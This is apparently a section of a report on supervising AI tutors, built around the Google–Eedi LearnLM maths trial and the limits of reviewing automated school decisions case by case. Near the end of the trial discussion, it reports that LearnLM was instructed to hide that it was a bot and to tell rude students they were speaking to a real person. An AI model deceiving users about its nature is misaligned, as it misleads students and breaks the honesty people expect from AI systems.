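### When tutors approved every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform company Eedi, describes a trial of the most intensive form of approval. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools.

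When students got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave 91 of them a pre-written hint matched to their mistake. The other 74 got a text chat, and the platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. The 17 tutors, who were experienced teachers, read every message LearnLM drafted and edited it until they would have been happy to send it themselves.

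| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the same question on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Solved the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat clearly beat the hints on the retry. The 5.5-point advantage of supervised AI over human tutors on the next unit is less certain because its 95 per cent credible interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points.

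The tutors approved 74.4 per cent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. The figure rises to 76.4 per cent if changes of one or two characters, often a deleted emoji, also count as approval. The most common reason for the 926 changes was pacing (44.3 per cent). LearnLM would keep asking a student to explain an answer she had already got right, and tutors changed the message to let her move on. Another 33.6 per cent of changes made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5 per cent adjusted its tone.

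A later check found no harmful messages and five factual errors, such as a draft that referred to three numbers when there were two. But the check covered only the messages tutors had changed, so the count excludes any errors that tutors approved by mistake.

Cost largely determines whether it remains worthwhile for a person to approve each message. In a small simulation after the trial, six tutors chatted with six colleagues who played students. With LearnLM's drafts, a tutor could handle about 41 sessions an hour, compared with 35 alone, and the cost per session fell from £0.997 to £0.861. The AI accounted for less than half a penny of the £0.861, and nearly all the rest paid for a person to read and approve the drafts.

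A session has about eight messages, so at that pace a tutor has roughly 11 seconds for each. On the same figures, supervising all 3,617 drafts would cost about £390, which is 42p for each message changed or £78 for each factual error found. £78 would buy more than two hours of tutoring.

Forty-two pence is cheap if the change keeps a frustrated student from giving up, but the trial can't show how often that happened, because no student chatted with LearnLM unsupervised. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* goes too far in suggesting that these results show AI can be a reliable instructional tool on its own.

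A larger trial started in 2026, with 1,525 students in ten schools according to Eedi's *Launched*. Tutors again review every message, so it can't settle the question either, but it may show what a tutor's knowledge adds. The registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), describes two versions of the AI. One receives only the current question, answer and misconception, while the other also receives the student's history. If the second version does better, some of what tutors contribute may be information that the school could give the software.

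Some evidence comes from classrooms where teachers supervised more loosely. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports a trial of Google's Gemini with 1,763 students. Teachers planned the lessons and moved around the room while students worked with the AI, but the account doesn't mention teachers approving individual messages. Maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the control group, and students who were already strong at maths gained most. The account comes from the developer, and it compares the AI lessons with ordinary lessons, not with AI lessons in which teachers approved each message.

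Having tutors approve every message seems worthwhile as a temporary stage. The company can use the first few thousand drafts to see where tutors step in, then fix the common problems in the software, starting with the endless follow-up questions. Then a tutor could watch many chats at once, join when a student asks to stop or keeps getting the same question wrong, and read a sample of the rest. If tutors had to join one session in four, the cost would fall from 86p to about 22p, and the same budget would cover nearly four times as many students.

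That conclusion holds best for maths questions with known answers and misconceptions, which is what LearnLM had to work with. In a chat about a history essay, the software would have much less information to use. Eedi had also instructed LearnLM to hide that it was a bot and to remind rude students that they were speaking to a real person. That reminder was roughly true because a tutor approved each message, so Eedi would have to change the instructions if tutors stopped doing so.

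When a student works alone at nine in the evening, the tutor could run without anyone watching, as Diebold wants, and a teacher could read the difficult chats the next day.

### What reviewing single cases can't repair

Some faults remain even when an educator reviews every case well. The most basic is that the model predicts the wrong thing. Suppose a school wants to find students who would benefit from tutoring but buys a model that predicts failure. A reviewer can correctly confirm each prediction, and the tutoring places will still go to the wrong students. The remedy is to avoid using the system for that decision. A school can test for this problem before it buys by asking staff which of last year's decisions they would have changed if they had known every score. If they would have changed very few, the scores aren't worth collecting.

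Some bias is visible only across many cases. If reviewers refuse tutoring to 30 per cent of students from one neighbourhood and 20 per cent of equally needy students from another, a reviewer who sees ten students from each will, on average, refuse three from the first and two from the second. About four times in ten, though, chance would produce a tie or reverse the order. With 200 students from each, the expected refusals are 60 and 40, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large if both groups were treated equally.

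Someone therefore has to audit decisions by group, using records from the whole school or from several schools together. In Boston, for example, school start times varied with family income across the city, but no head teacher could have seen this from one school's timetable. An audit should count offers, refusals and results, because groups that receive equal offers can take them up at different rates.

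Reviewers never see the students the system doesn't flag. The asymmetric rule doesn't protect these students, since they get neither an offer nor a refusal. Universal screening reaches them, as it did in the gifted programme. To find students who need support, a school could ask all 1,000 students three short questions each term about what is getting in the way of their work and whether they want help. At a minute per answer sheet, staff would need about 17 hours to read them, a quarter of the time they would spend reviewing alerts.

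Appeals can correct individual mistakes, including a reviewer's, but only if students know about the decision. A school that offers 50 places should tell every family that the places exist, how it chose students, and whom to ask for another review. The Regulatory Review criticises Boston for giving unhappy families no appeal process, and suggests a tool to show people how changing one outcome would affect everybody else. Confident parents will appeal more often, so form tutors should be able to appeal for students whose parents don't.

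Review can't create more places in a support programme. In the earlier example, 110 alerts remained after careful review but there were only 50 places, which leaves 60 students on a waiting list. Ten hours of tutoring for each of them would cost about £21,000 at the British rate of £35.29 an hour used in the LearnLM trial. Whether to fund that is a decision for whoever sets the budget, not for the head of year reviewing the files.

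A school that replaces its 50 places with AI tutors can't yet assume that its students will gain as much, though governments may hope that the software will make this spending unnecessary. Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, points out that the gain of about five months that the British government cited for its AI tutoring plan comes from studies of one-to-one tuition by adults. The head of the Education Endowment Foundation, which produced that research, told the reporter that evidence on AI tutoring is "in its infancy".
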